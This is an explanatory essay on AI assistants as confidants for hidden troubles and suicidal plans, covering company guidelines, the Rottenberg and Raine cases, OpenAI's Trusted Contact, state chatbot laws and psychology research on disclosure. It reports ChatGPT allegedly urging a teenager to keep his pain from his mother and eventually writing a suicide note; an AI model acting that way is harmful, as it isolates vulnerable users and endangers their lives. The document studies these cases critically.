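The companies that make the main assistants publish documents on how the assistants should behave, and parts of these resemble the bridge view. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* allows Claude to give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while showing that it cares whether the person has other good sources of support. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Users can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, if there are no signs of risk. When a life is in danger, Claude should always be willing to point users to emergency services or basic safety information.

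A user who has heard enough about therapists can turn the suggestion off, and few helpers in the literature on first aid or gatekeepers offer that option so plainly. It is harder to judge whether a user would, on reflection, endorse keeping a secret. A man who tells only an AI about his drinking might endorse that arrangement tonight and regret it in a year, and the assistant has to guess which judgment counts. Anthropic's research on how people use Claude for emotional purposes says that Claude is "not designed for emotional support and connection", although people use it that way. The company wants to avoid exploiting users' emotions to increase engagement or revenue. *Protecting well being of users* adds that Claude should respond with empathy and be honest about its limits as an AI.

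OpenAI moved towards the bridge view in October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress and guide people "toward real-world support". In the company's own tests, responses that fell short of its standard became 65% to 80% less frequent, but the tests did not measure whether anyone reached support. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* described a change to the Model Spec, its document on intended behaviour, to make explicit that the model should support and respect users' real-world relationships. The company also added emotional reliance on AI to its pre-release safety tests.

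On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. One is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage, directly relevant to secrets, which says that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency "by substituting its own judgment". The model may raise facts or consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, for example when someone is about to send an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide later as a decision they have made.

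By that standard, an assistant may tell the Elon respondent what usually leads to forced treatment, and may ask what the family would want to know. It may not decide that the respondent secretly wants to be found out and then work towards that. This is close to the most careful version of the bridge view, and it rules out the disguised quiz.

The products don't necessarily follow these documents. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that, by OpenAI's own account, its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. One difficult case is a person who relies on an assistant because it is separate from their other sources of support. Supporting that person's real-world relationships and respecting their choice can require opposite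 replies, and a general commitment to both doesn't settle which should take priority.

In 2025, Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app were much narrower. They mainly listed kinds of output Gemini should avoid, including instructions for suicide and self-harm.

### When nobody nearby is safe

Directing a user to another person is of little use if that person is dangerous. One of the people who wrote to Ajmani and colleagues said, "I don't have any support besides my boyfriend", and the boyfriend was the problem. Another was in distress over being LGBTQ+, had just fought with family, was not out to them or to friends, and lived in a homophobic area. If asked to name someone supportive, this person might have no one to name, which might well make the night worse. The community-helper model is particularly weak here because it favours the sources of help that people nearby already use,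 and in a hostile town those may include the pastor, the teacher or the aunt from whom the person is hiding.

An interviewee who runs a support group for people with obsessive compulsive disorder said that human connection is more worthwhile than turning to ChatGPT because it is harder. That may be true in a group whose members all share the condition, but if a user could lose their home by confiding in someone, the difficulty is a reason to be careful.

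Supporters of the view can reply that the first person the user tells can be a stranger. A closeted teenager can call an LGBTQ+ line or join an online peer group without giving a name, and a woman whose boyfriend frightens her can speak to a domestic abuse service before she tells a friend. The caller can hang up if the stranger reacts badly, and nobody at home will have learned anything. A good reaction gives the caller some evidence, perhaps for the first time, that a person can hear the secret without punishing them for it. An assistant can make this step easier by checking the line's policy on calling emergency services, explaining what the volunteer will probably ask, and rehearsing the opening sentence with the user.

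The reply is plausible, but the testimonies offer it little support. None of the 53 reported reaching a helpline, and 28 had never tried one in any crisis. Defenders can fairly say that repeating a helpline number is the plain referral they object to, and that nobody in the study is known to have practised a call beforehand. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a supported referral to a stranger would work better.

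Preparing someone in this way also puts their privacy at risk, because a conversation about whom to tell may leave a record of the secret together with the names of the people who don't know it. Ajmani and colleagues acknowledge that such conversations may require more information, kept for longer, than a refusal would. They want companies to collect as little of it as possible, limit how they share it, not train on it, and let users delete it. Being able to delete it matters most to someone hiding something from a partner who picks up their phone. An assistant can also help them plan without asking for names.

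Supporters should also accept that some users will confide only in an anonymous stranger, or in no person at all. A gay teenager may have good reason to tell nobody at home until he has moved out, which could take years. As long as he is not in danger, the first-aiders' practice of leaving the offer open suits him, because he can return to the question when he likes while the assistant keeps helping him with the rest of his life.

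## The case for bringing in a person even when the user objects

Leaving the offer open works much less well for someone who has chosen a date to die, because there may be no later conversation. Supporters of bringing in a person therefore accept escalating to a human above some level of danger, through a notification or report that the user does not control at that moment.

### What Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT

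Sophie Rottenberg, an American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. Five months later, her best friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with ChatGPT. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote about them in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025) and later shared the whole log for NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

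Rottenberg mostly used ChatGPT for tasks such as finding recipes, writing cover letters and naming a puppy. She had also given it a prompt, popular on Reddit, that made it act as a therapist called Harry. According to WKBW, a Buffalo television station, the prompt included instructions to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals.

ChatGPT referred her to other people for help anyway. Around early November 2024, she wrote that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving but didn't want to, because it would destroy her family. ChatGPT urged her to reach out to someone right away. At other times it advised her to see a therapist, consider medication, write a safety plan and call 988, and it suggested breathing exercises and gratitude lists.

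She had people to turn to. She had moved in with her parents, and her father, a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself, helped her find a therapist. But she told ChatGPT that she wasn't being truthful with the therapist, and that she had told nobody about her suicidal thoughts and didn't plan to. Her best friend didn't know how bad things were either.

NPR's headline is slightly too strong, because by Reiley's account Rottenberg told her parents in December that she was suicidal. She also told them not to worry and described the crisis as temporary. Her parents knew about the suicidal thoughts two months before she died, but apparently not that she had once set a time.

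Reiley thinks the chatbot catered to her daughter's impulse "to hide the worst", though she does not think it killed her. She told NPR that without the chatbot, more of Sophie's distress would probably have spilled over into her relationships with real people, and "she might be alive today." In her essay, Reiley asks whether the developers should have programmed it to report the danger to someone who could intervene. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity and read the log for NPR, makes a criticism closer to the bridge view. She says the chatbot never explored why Sophie didn't want to tell her therapist, and never helped her find a way to do it.

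Besides keeping her secret, ChatGPT helped Reiley's daughter with a suicide note. NPR reports that it refused twice and wrote one the third time she asked. Reiley says her daughter asked it to improve a note so that it would hurt her parents less.

The case shows that someone with a therapist and an attentive family can hide a suicidal plan from all of them and still tell a chatbot. It also shows that a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help, even against its instructions, without the user acting on the advice. It can't show that Rottenberg would have told people more if ChatGPT had not existed, since people hid suicidal plans long before chatbots. It also can't show that a report would have saved her, because she died even after her parents learned part of the truth, though a report in November might have made her reassurances in December less convincing. Cases like hers come to light because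 someone died, and reporters don't get to read the logs of people who confide in a chatbot at night and feel better in the morning.

### The allegation in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They mainly allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death, but they also say it discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

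*First Amended Complaint* (Raine and Raine) alleges that Adam told ChatGPT about a suicide attempt and, a few hours later, described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health. The chatbot allegedly replied that for now it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. The chatbot allegedly urged him not to, adding, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." The complaint also quotes the chatbot offering to think through who might be safest to talk to if he ever wanted to, or to "keep it just here, just us."

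OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer to the suit, reported by Claims Journal (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. It also says he told ChatGPT that people he had repeatedly asked for help, including some he trusted, had ignored him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was trying to find fault in everyone else, including Adam.

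No trial has tested the allegation. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the case among the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, a group of suits that California's courts are handling together. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) shows that in August the judge was still choosing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. The litigation could take years, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe four more private suits whose lawyers expect them to join the group, and separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed in October.

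If the quotations are fair, ChatGPT advised secrecy, which is as wrong under the keep-the-confidence view as under the other two. So the allegation doesn't by itself show that an assistant must report. The better evidence for reporting is that Adam wanted somebody to notice, by both sides' accounts. According to the complaint, he hoped someone would find the sign and stop him, and according to OpenAI's answer, he repeatedly asked for help. Alerting his parents would have done roughly what he said he wanted.

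The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. His father, Matthew Raine, told a Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) that OpenAI doesn't call parents or the authorities in such cases, and said, "We only found out by chance."

### What a human listener would have to do

Reiley points out that most therapists work under codes of ethics that limit confidentiality and prioritize preventing suicide. When a client mentions suicidal thoughts, the therapist will typically interrupt the session to go through a checklist and make a safety plan. In a serious case, the therapist may press for hospital treatment or arrange it against the client's will. A friend has no such code, but few people would think well of a friend who knew when someone planned to kill themselves, told nobody, and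 kept recommending breathing exercises.

Supporters argue that knowing what a user is hiding can create a duty to bring in a person. A chatbot can't drive to someone's house, but the company that runs it employs people who can make a phone call, and its software may already have flagged the conversation. Supporters see no reason the company should owe the user less than a friend would just because the user typed to a machine.

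One answer is that therapists, who have a duty to act, can also judge when action is needed. They have met the client, ask about plans and means, and can tell a bad week from an emergency. Reiley complains that Harry never made such an assessment. A company that reported people with no assessment would be copying the most intrusive part of a therapist's job without the part that justifies it. Another answer is that these duties may be why the user is talking to a chatbot. Reiley suspects that her daughter kept her darkest thoughts from her therapist for fear of being hospitalized, a fear the Elon respondent with bipolar disorder shared. If ChatGPT had been under the same duties and open about them, Rottenberg might have hidden her plan from it too.

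Supporters also treat the hiding itself as a sign of risk. Suicidal people often feel like a burden, as the psychologist Jennifer Lockman notes in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), and that gives them a reason to keep quiet. Secrecy alone is a poor guide to danger, since plenty of people tell only an AI about hair loss or an unhappy marriage and are in no danger of dying. It matters much more when the user has a suicide plan, because then nobody else can act. Even if hiding the plan made Rottenberg no more likely to die, it meant that only ChatGPT had been told the date.

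Setting the level of danger at which to bring in a person is hard for a product with so many users. OpenAI has said that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR calculates that this is more than 1.35 million people a week if ChatGPT has 900 million users. In his testimony, Raine cites an estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 1,500 people a week may talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then kill themselves. These rough figures suggest that about one in 900 of the people who show such signs in a given week goes on to die.

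If a company escalated every such conversation, it would therefore bring in a person for hundreds of users who would have lived for every one who would have died. Many of those hundreds would welcome the help or need it anyway. Others would face the exposure, the police visit or the hospital bill that Trans Lifeline's callers fear. Having staff review each conversation first would reduce needless alerts, but at ten minutes a conversation it would take more than 5,000 full-time reviewers. A workable threshold has to be much higher than any mention of suicide, and could reasonably include a stated time, access to means or a recent attempt.

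Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, suggested to NPR that a trained person might join the conversation at some point and ask what is going on. Nobody the user knows would be told, so a closeted teenager or a woman hiding her illness from her husband would lose much less than if the family were called. The trained person could also make the assessment that Harry never made. But someone who chose the AI because no human was listening might well close the window when a human joined.

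### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI has built a milder form of escalation into ChatGPT. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, May 7, 2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults choose in advance a person the company may alert.

The user opens the settings and names one adult, such as a friend or relative. That person gets an invitation that explains the role and includes the user's name and email address. The arrangement takes effect only if they accept within a week. If they decline or don't answer, the user can choose someone else.

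After that, automated systems look for conversations in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern. When they flag one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out to that person first, and suggests ways to start the conversation. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that no conversation goes to human review unless the user has seen this notice. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the conversation, and the company aims to finish the review within an hour. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or within ChatGPT. The message says that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and asks the contact to check in with the user, but it includes no quotations or transcript.

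The notice gives the user a last chance to tell the contact personally, much as a first-aider would involve someone in deciding whom else to tell. The user can also remove the contact in the settings at any time, although OpenAI doesn't explain whether this would stop a message already under review. The message is short, which protects the rest of the secret. If a man is suicidal because he is hiding that he is gay, the contact can learn that he is in danger without the message itself outing him. But by then strangers at OpenAI have read the conversation, and an hour can be a long time for someone in danger. OpenAI warns users that the feature is not an emergency service.

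Suppose Rottenberg had been able to use it and had named her mother. Her message about Thanksgiving might have triggered an alert in early November, about a month before she told her parents anything. The alert would not have mentioned the date, but Reiley would have known that something serious had come up and could have asked about it before her daughter had prepared a reassuring account.

NPR found that ChatGPT did little to tell users about the feature. The reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never seen a prompt to set it up, and a colleague who created her first account to test it saw no mention of it either. When she asked the voice version about it directly, it replied that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when a user is typing and seems suicidal. That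 is late to ask someone to follow the setup steps, which Whiteside found simple but thought might be harder to follow when very upset. Wilcox would rather the company offered the feature to everyone before any emergency.

A user who is determined to hide something is also the least likely to enrol. Lockman expects people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant to do so. Those who want such an arrangement, like the members of Whiteside's peer support groups, have mostly talked to people about suicide already. Wilcox adds that a user can open another account with no contact attached, and that if the person invited doesn't accept, the invitation could cause new strain between that person and the user. OpenAI says adoption has been "good" but has given no numbers.

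Asking users to name a contact at sign-up would answer part of this objection. Many people who later have something to hide start out using ChatGPT for recipes and job applications, and they might name a friend while they are well, as they would on a form at the doctor's. This wouldn't help with someone who refuses from the start. Trusted Contact can override a user's wishes in the moment only because the user agreed to it earlier. Under the strict version of the view, an assistant should bring in a person even if the user has never agreed, which Trusted Contact doesn't do.

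### Alerts to parents

Alerts about teenagers come closer to that. After the Raine suit, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and receive an alert when a linked account shows signs of acute distress. The alert goes to the parent or guardian, not to an adult the teenager has picked.

Matthew Raine's testimony is a strong argument for such alerts. He and his wife thought ChatGPT was a study tool and had no idea that their son, Adam, was suicidal. By the family's account, Adam told ChatGPT that he lived for his family and thought they were good people. An alert to a family like this reaches people who will help.

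In a hostile home, an alert to parents may reach the people the teenager is afraid of. The 14-year-old who hides from his parents that he is gay might be suicidal because of what he expects them to do. Even an alert that mentions only distress gives them a reason to question him and look through his phone, where the conversations may be. It could expose him much as a visit from emergency services could expose Trans Lifeline's young callers. Linked accounts don't show that a home is safe, since a controlling parent has at least as much reason to link them as a caring one. A neglectful parent may never link them, and then nobody gets an alert.

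Teenagers who are afraid of a parent have the best reason to choose who is told about them, but OpenAI doesn't let them. Trusted Contact is only for adults, and its help page directs younger users to the parental controls. Letting teenagers nominate an aunt or a school counsellor as well would reduce the risk, though some parents would object to a company going around them. Human reviewers could also check the conversation, since a boy who is afraid of his father has often said so there. If a child may die tonight, someone has to be told, even at the risk of exposing him, but it need not be his father. When the danger is less immediate, alerting a home he has described as unsafe is much harder to justify.

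### What the law requires

American states have begun to regulate chatbots that people confide in, but the main laws of 2025 require less than Reiley or the Raines ask for.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators may not let these chatbots talk to users without a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include giving users who express suicidal thoughts a notice that refers them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many notices they issued, without identifying anyone. People injured by a violation can sue.

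New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, is similar. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and then refer the user to a service such as 988. The state's attorney general enforces the law. Its definition of an AI companion is narrower and fits companion apps better than general assistants, because the system must be designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, raising emotional questions unprompted and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

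As passed, neither law requires the company to tell another person. Both require a plain referral, which ChatGPT gave Sophie Rottenberg more than once. An operator can comply fully even if the user ignores every notice. California's yearly count will show how often chatbots give out a helpline number, but not whether users call it.

Illinois took a different approach in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with the client's consent, for tasks such as keeping records. They may not let it communicate with clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions on its own. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that doesn't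 claim to be therapy. An app that sold Harry as a therapist would break this law. The act doesn't stop anyone from telling a chatbot a secret, and it is less clear how it applies to a general assistant when the user supplies the therapist prompt.

### Should an AI refuse to be a confidant?

Under a stronger version of this view, the assistant would refuse to hear intimate troubles at all, explain that these should be shared with people, and direct the user to someone they could talk to. ChatGPT once did something similar with self-harm. According to Raine and Raine, it originally refused outright when a user asked about the subject, but in May 2024 OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to give users a space to feel "heard and understood". The Raine family describes the old rule as a critical protection.

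The best argument for refusing is that the pain of carrying a secret alone pushes people to tell someone, and confiding in a chatbot eases that pain. The user then feels less pressure to tell another person, though nobody who could visit, notice a change or call a doctor has learned anything. If so, better replies don't solve the problem, and a warm and sensible chatbot may do more harm than a clumsy one because it gives more relief. Reiley makes this kind of claim about her daughter, whose distress she believes would otherwise have spilled over to her friend, therapist or parents. She has campaigned for regulation rather than asking chatbots to refuse, but she fears that they make it easier to avoid talking to people about the hardest things.

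The argument assumes that the user has someone to tell. Rottenberg had at least four people. The closeted person who wrote to Ajmani and colleagues after a family fight may have had none that night, and a refusal would have left that person alone with the same distress. If OpenAI's account is true, Adam Raine had already reached out to people and believed they had ignored him. It is also far from certain that pushing users to tell someone leads them to do it. Some people keep a secret for decades, and some suicidal people die without revealing theirs.

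It is also hard to decide when an assistant should refuse. Adam began with geometry and chemistry homework, then talked about feeling bored and empty, and mentioned suicide some weeks later. An assistant that refused at the first mention of loneliness would turn away millions of people in no danger. If it waited until he mentioned suicide, it would have listened to everything else and then stopped at the worst moment, like the chatbots that answer a teenager's first admission with a hotline number.

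A more limited refusal avoids most of these drawbacks. The assistant can listen without posing as a therapist or offering to keep things "just us". It can tell the user plainly that it can't check on them tomorrow, and that someone who can should know about a plan to die. People who think the relief of confiding is itself harmful would still object.

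## Does telling someone help, and when does it backfire?

It makes sense to steer users towards other people only if telling someone usually leaves them better off, and to leave the choice to them only if they can judge fairly well when it wouldn't. Psychologists have studied both questions, though mostly with secrets much milder than a suicide plan or a sexuality that could get a teenager thrown out of his home.

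### What a secret does to the person keeping it

Slepian, Chun and Mason (2017) argue in *The Experience of Secrecy* that most of the harm from keeping a secret comes when nobody is asking about it, rather than when the person is dodging questions or watching their words. They collected secrets from 2,000 people and sorted them into 38 kinds, including addiction, infidelity, self-harm and planned marriage proposals. In each of three studies, another 200 people went through the list. Nearly all of them were keeping at least one such secret. On average, they were keeping 13 and had told nobody about five of those.

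In two of the studies, participants estimated how often in the past month they had hidden each secret in conversation, and how often it had come to mind when the person they were hiding it from wasn't there. They had hidden a typical secret about twice but thought about it four or five times. The more often a secret came to mind, the worse they said it had made their lives. How often they hid it made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for how often it came to mind. So a man who lives alone and never has to lie about his drinking may still suffer from keeping it secret.

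Someone who is already miserable may brood more and also blame the secret, so these answers don't establish what causes what. Two later studies in the same paper followed people over time and found the same pattern, which is better evidence. But the average harm may be small. When Slepian and colleagues compared current secrets with ones that people no longer kept, they could attribute only about 0.04 points of lower well-being to the extra brooding, on a scale from −6 to 6. That average includes secret hobbies and surprises for other people, which presumably do far less harm than a hidden suicide plan.

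### What changes when someone tells

In 2019, Slepian and Moulton-Tetlock studied more than 10,000 secrets to find out whether telling someone helps. *Revealing secrets* (Nguyen and Slepian, 2022) reports that people in the study who told someone tended to receive support, those who received support felt better able to cope, and those who felt able to cope thought about the secret less and had better well-being. People feel better when the conversation gives them a new way to see the secret. Venting doesn't explain the benefit, and on its own it can leave people feeling worse. Slepian adds in *Scientific American* that one conversation can be enough, even if the person keeps the secret from everyone else.

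The woman who hides her drinking from her husband could therefore confide in her sister without telling him. Nguyen and Slepian distinguish this from confessing, which means telling the person the secret was kept from. Confession can relieve guilt and shame, but it can also damage or destroy the relationship, and the Association for Psychological Science's *The Costs of the Secrets We Keep* reports Slepian's view that there is too little research on it. An assistant has less evidence for urging the woman to be honest with her husband than for asking whether anyone outside the marriage could help.

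Even the evidence on telling an outsider comes mainly from people who chose to do it. They tend to pick listeners who are compassionate and assertive, and many probably pick a good moment too. Someone who has told nobody may have considered the available friends and relatives and found none suitable. People who told someone are doing better, but this doesn't show that those who kept quiet would have benefited from telling. Slepian was also involved in most of this work, including the later studies summarised by Liu, Kalokerinos and Slepian (2023), which again link harm to brooding rather than hiding. The findings would be more convincing if other groups replicated them.

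Even a kind listener may repeat a secret. Nguyen and Slepian cite an estimate that listeners may pass on 26% of the secrets people tell them. Listeners are more likely to repeat a secret if they find it immoral, and more likely to tell someone they feel close to. A boy who confides in his aunt therefore risks her telling his mother if the two women are close, even if his aunt is fond of him.

Secrets can burden listeners as well, especially those closest to the teller. But listeners report being glad to be trusted and feeling closer to the person who told them. The man who kept his troubles from his father, who had cancer, was probably right that they would be a burden, but he may not have considered that his father might also have been glad to know.

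### The listener's reaction

Chaudoir and Fisher's 2010 disclosure processes model is an influential account of how people with a concealable stigma decide whether to tell someone and what happens next. It has five parts: the person's initial goals, the telling itself, the processes by which it has an effect, the outcomes, and a feedback loop in which one experience of telling shapes the next decision. *I Didn’t Want the Psychotic Thing to Get Out*, a study of adolescents with psychosis, gives an example of the loop. A participant called Jacob had learned that some people could handle the news and others would withdraw, so he made sure that those he expected to withdraw saw him functioning well before he told them.

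Some of the goals are approach goals, which aim at something good such as support or closeness. Others are avoidance goals, which aim to prevent something bad such as rejection. *HIV Disclosure and Low HIV Stigma in a Gay Serodiscordant Couple* found both in the same man, depending on whom he was thinking of telling. According to *Disclosing Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, a review of 34 studies, avoidance goals also seemed to lead some patients to tell people about their illness rather than hide it. For instance, a patient might explain the illness to colleagues before they draw worse conclusions from long absences.

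Research on sexual assault and domestic violence supports the model's emphasis on what happens after the telling. Thoresen, Blix and colleagues (2025), in *Social reactions to disclosure and perceived social support*, studied people in the first six months after a sexual assault. Others' reactions to the disclosure were linked to survivors' mental health even after the researchers accounted for how much support survivors felt they had in general. Unkind reactions seem to matter more reliably than kind ones. *What Survivors of Sexual Violence Want When Disclosing Their Experiences* notes that emotional and practical support reduced symptoms of post-traumatic stress in some studies but made no difference to distress in others. Blaming survivors or trying to dictate their decisions was associated with more distress.

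*An Attempt to Conceptualize the Phenomenon of Stigma* summarises a 2019 study by Woerner, Wyatt and Sullivan that shows the imbalance more clearly. The study's 173 participants had told someone about violence by a partner, and they fell into three groups according to the reactions they received. Those who had received mainly negative reactions had the most depression and post-traumatic stress. The other two groups, one with many positive reactions and one with few reactions of either kind, did not differ in symptom severity. If this pattern is general, negative reactions harm people more than positive reactions help them.

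The imbalance could partly reflect how people perceive reactions, since someone with severe symptoms may remember a clumsy reply as a cruel one. In an experiment reported in *Disclosure of Sexual Victimization*, Catton, Dorahy and Yogeeswaran (2023) had 142 students describe a distressing personal event and gave them validating, invalidating or no feedback. Invalidating feedback only partly produced shame. Whether students felt invalidated predicted their shame better than the feedback itself did. A user might likewise feel ashamed after a reply that most people would find kind.

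### When hiding protects people

*The mental health of sexual minority adults*, by Pachankis and colleagues (2015), gives reasons to expect both benefit and harm when lesbian, gay and bisexual people hide their sexual orientation. Hiding spares them discrimination and the mental health problems that follow from it, but the strain of hiding is associated with shame, guilt, damaged relationships, depression and anxiety.

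*Perceived Stress and Outness* found that closeted men were less likely to be depressed than men who were out, but closeted women were more likely to be depressed than women who were out. *Minority Stressors, Rumination, and Psychological Distress in Lesbian, Gay, and Bisexual Individuals* reports that other studies also had mixed results. Some linked being out with more distress, some linked it with less, and some found no link. Most found that people who are out face more prejudice.

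These comparisons can't show that hiding protected the men from depression, because men who were already struggling may have come out to find support. They also provide little information about any particular listener. A man may be out to his friends but not to his father, and all of the risk may come from his father. The reaction matters here too. *Parenting Desire and Minority Stress in Lesbians and Gay Men* cites work by Ryan and colleagues in which negative reactions to coming out were associated with depression and low self-esteem.

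People who depend on the person they tell can lose that person's support as well as their good opinion. A teenager could lose his home, and a disabled adult could lose the daily care a partner provides. In *Social relationships, mental health, and stigma*, a study of people with HIV in western Kenya, participants mostly told supportive people they trusted. But some kept the diagnosis from people close to them because telling could threaten an important relationship or the support they received.

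### Do people expect worse than they get?

If people generally overestimate how badly others will react to their secrets, many users who tell only an AI are hiding things for poor reasons. *Let It Go* (Kardas, Kumar and Epley, 2023) reports twelve experiments on whether they do, some with hypothetical secrets and some with real ones.

In one of them, participants thought of something negative they had kept from the other participants, predicted how the listener would judge them, and then told either someone they knew or a stranger they had met minutes earlier. Most took part by video call. The secrets ranged from never having learned to ride a bike to having had two abortions. In the 61 pairs of the main analysis, tellers expected the listener to think less of them, but on average listeners' opinions hardly changed. Strangers even rated the tellers as more trustworthy afterwards.

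Telling a stranger also brought more relief. On a scale from 0 to 10, the burden of the secret fell from 4.3 to 2.1 for people who told a stranger and from 4.6 to 4.0 for people who told someone they knew, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. Yet people had expected strangers to judge them more harshly and were less keen to confide in them. The experiment was small, and the two groups may have chosen different kinds of secrets, but the result gives some support to the idea that a user's first human listener should be a stranger.

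Another experiment randomly assigned 151 couples to have one partner reveal a secret to the other, have one partner think of a secret but withhold it, or just talk. Partners who heard a secret did not rate the teller as less honest or trustworthy than before, and their mood improved slightly. The tellers had expected worse, and so had the people who withheld their secrets, which suggests that thinking about a secret is enough to make people pessimistic about how others see them.

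When participants admitted to a new acquaintance that they had just lied, the listener thought somewhat less well of them two weeks later than right after the admission, but still better than the participants had predicted.

Kardas and colleagues give good evidence that people are too pessimistic about revealing ordinary embarrassments and misdeeds. It is much less clear whether this applies to severely stigmatized secrets. For ethical reasons, they did not ask participants to reveal their most serious secrets. In the experiment with strangers and acquaintances, participants chose something they were willing to share, and one university told them to avoid anything that could damage the relationship. These sensible precautions excluded many of the secrets that people tell only an AI.

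Kardas and colleagues argue that the error may be just as large for graver secrets, because people would also expect worse reactions to them. In one of their hypothetical experiments, people underestimated forgiveness more when the secret was worse. But the listeners only imagined forgiving someone, which is easier than doing it. The researchers list homosexuality among the kinds of secret they didn't test separately, and they measured opinions and moods, not whether anyone lost a home or a job. A teenager who expects his parents to throw him out is predicting what they will do, so the finding that listeners usually think better of people than expected doesn't address his fear.

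### Does it help to urge people to tell?

Urging people to tell may not help, even if telling does. A direct test would randomly assign people with serious secrets either to be encouraged to tell someone or to be listened to without steering, then follow both groups for months. None of the research above did this. The couples experiment comes closest, since it instructed some people to reveal a secret. But it left out the six pairs in which the person refused or failed to tell, and the effect of urging matters most for people like them.

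In the last experiment by Kardas and colleagues, 150 participants lied to another participant on the researchers' instructions, then chose whether to admit it. Of those told that people tend to judge such lies mildly, 92% admitted the lie, compared with 56% of those told nothing. This suggests that accurate information about likely reactions can change what people do without anyone pushing them.

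However, 76% of the participants who heard that people judge such lies harshly also admitted to lying, more than in the group that heard nothing. The researchers suggest that the warning may have implied that others had confessed, or that a known risk is easier to face than an unknown one. Either way, almost any remark about telling may nudge people towards it. The experimenters also had earlier results to support the prediction that people would judge the lies mildly. An assistant has no such evidence about a particular user's father. If it reassures a boy that parents are usually kinder than their children fear, it may lead him to act on an average that doesn't apply to him.

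Pressure may also do harm. In *How Much Is It Weighing on You?*, which develops a questionnaire on the burden of secrets, people who felt strong outside pressure to reveal a secret were more anxious, depressed and distressed at the time, but the pressure did not predict later changes in these feelings. This is weak evidence that pressure causes distress, because distressed people may attract more pressure or notice it more. Together with the finding about people who try to dictate survivors' decisions, it is still a reason for an assistant to be careful about pressing users to disclose. *Honest, Open, Proud to support disclosure decisions* describes a programme for people with mental illness that deliberately does not push them to disclose.

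### When telling is worth the risk

The same advice can be good for one user and bad for another, and a simple calculation helps show why. Suppose a good reaction would leave the user better off by G than saying nothing, and a bad one would leave them worse off by L. If p is the chance of a good reaction, the expected gain from telling is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p is greater than L/(G + L).

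An adult who tells a close friend about depression might gain 4 points from a good reaction, since the friend could listen and help find a doctor, and lose 2 from a bad one, mostly through embarrassment. The numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters. Telling is worthwhile if the chance of a good reaction is more than 2/6, or one in three. A gay teenager who comes out to hostile parents might also gain 4 points from a good reaction, but he could lose 12 from a bad one because he might end up without a home. For him, telling is worthwhile if the chance of a good reaction is more than 12/16, or three in four.

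Excessive pessimism then matters much more for the adult. Suppose each of them puts the chance of a good reaction at 25% when it is really 60%. The adult stays silent and misses an expected gain of 1.6. The teenager is just as wrong, but even at the true odds, telling his parents would bring an expected loss of 2.4. So even if Kardas and colleagues' finding held for severe stigma, it would not follow that he should tell them. An assistant that corrected his estimate without mentioning how much he could lose could talk him into a bad decision.

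Adding other people to the calculation can change the answer in either direction. Suppose the teenager has an aunt who is certain to be kind, so telling her is worth 4. If she might tell his parents, and their finding out would subtract 12, telling her is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below one in three. That chance depends partly on how close she is to his mother.

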